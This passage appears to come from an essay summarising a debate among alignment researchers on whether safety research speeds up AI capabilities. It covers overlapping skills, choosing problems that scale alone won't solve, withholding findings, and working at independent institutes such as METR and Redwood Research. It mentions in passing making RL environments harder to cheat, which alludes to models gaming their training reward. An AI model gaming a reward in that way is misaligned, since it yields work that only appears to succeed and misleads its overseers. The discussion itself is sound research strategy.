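His first objection is a more extreme form of the shared skills problem. A company that wants to move a human researcher to capability work may have to offer more money, and the researcher can refuse or resign. The company can move an AI system just by changing its task. The effect of a better automated researcher would therefore depend largely on how a company divided its computing power between alignment and capability. If it gave alignment a tenth of its automated research, most of the benefit would go to capability.

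Marks's best answer is that the two kinds of research may need somewhat different abilities. Much safety work involves tasks with no clear score, such as investigating an incident and writing an accurate account of it. AI systems currently help less with these tasks than with ones a program can check, so better methods for tasks with no clear score might do more for safety.

Ngo expects such methods to be the next big advance in capability too, because companies also want to train models on work that is hard to grade. He fears the methods will be good enough to produce training data for today's models but not to supervise much stronger ones. A commenter who had worked on OpenAI's reinforcement learning team also thought it was a mistake to make models better at conceptual research in the hope of helping alignment.

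### Would less overlap help?

One remedy is for safety researchers to choose work that capability teams have little use for. Ren and colleagues recommend working on problems that scale alone won't solve and using benchmarks whose scores don't rise with capability. Ngo prefers research aimed at a deep scientific understanding of AI, including mathematical work on how agents reason.

Researchers who avoid questions relevant to capability may find it harder to tell whether they are making progress. Marks argues in the comments on *What just happened?* that practical uses help separate real insights from illusions, and that researchers who avoid every such question will do worse science. They also need to try simple methods first, because if debate seemed to work, they couldn't tell whether the debate itself had helped without comparing it with plain RLHF. Ngo agrees that researchers shouldn't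 put questions off limits, but he thinks they learn more by studying something surprising than by asking only whether a method works.

Christiano also warned that if alignment researchers avoided everything useful to AI companies, they might do no engineering at all. They would then struggle to put their own ideas into practice when it mattered.

### Keeping results private

Researchers can also withhold findings that might speed up AI, but then others can't check the work or build on it. Withholding findings may not delay progress much, either. The commenter from OpenAI's reinforcement learning team had urged EleutherAI, a research group, not to publicise the discovery that models do better when they reason step by step, but now doubts that this made a difference.

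Researchers who withhold ideas also get little credit. One commenter suggested publishing a "hash", a short code computed from a document, which reveals nothing about the idea but can later prove that the document existed. Another had considered this and decided against it, because proving that you had a good version of an idea takes careful writing and perhaps experiments, which is a lot of work for something you don't intend to use.

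Keeping results secret within a company may be the worst arrangement, because the company's capability team can still use them while safety researchers elsewhere never see them. Marks says he has been publishing less. Some of his work is routine, some would reveal how Anthropic trains its models, and some makes models more valuable, so to publish it he would have to argue with colleagues who worry about helping competitors.

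### Working at independent institutes

Safety researchers could instead work outside the companies. In his comments on *What just happened?*, Marks recommends METR, the UK's AI Security Institute and the nonprofit Redwood Research as far better choices than a job speeding up one's preferred AI company. He also recommends safety teams at AI companies, though he thinks some of their members should perhaps leave for the independent groups.

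An institute with no capability team can't transfer its staff to capability work, but they can still resign and join a company, and anyone can use the methods the institute publishes.

Researchers outside the companies also get less practice with commercial models. Marks thinks many safety researchers need that experience, partly to notice simple improvements, such as making an RL environment harder to cheat, and partly to introduce new safeguards quickly. Outside researchers can also have trouble raising money, though the trouble doesn't always last. Jan Kulveit's research group, ACS, struggled to raise funds after avoiding capability work, but he says its funding has increased since 2026 and it is growing again.

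Another commenter worried that if safety depends on how careful the builders are, it could suffer when everyone who is afraid of the technology leaves the companies. Marks is less concerned about this at Anthropic, where many capability researchers already care about safety. He also expects employees to lose influence as AI systems take over more of the research.

He favours requiring AI companies to devote substantial computing power to safety research and to publish that research. Independent researchers could then learn from experiments they couldn't afford to run, but every capability team could learn from them too.
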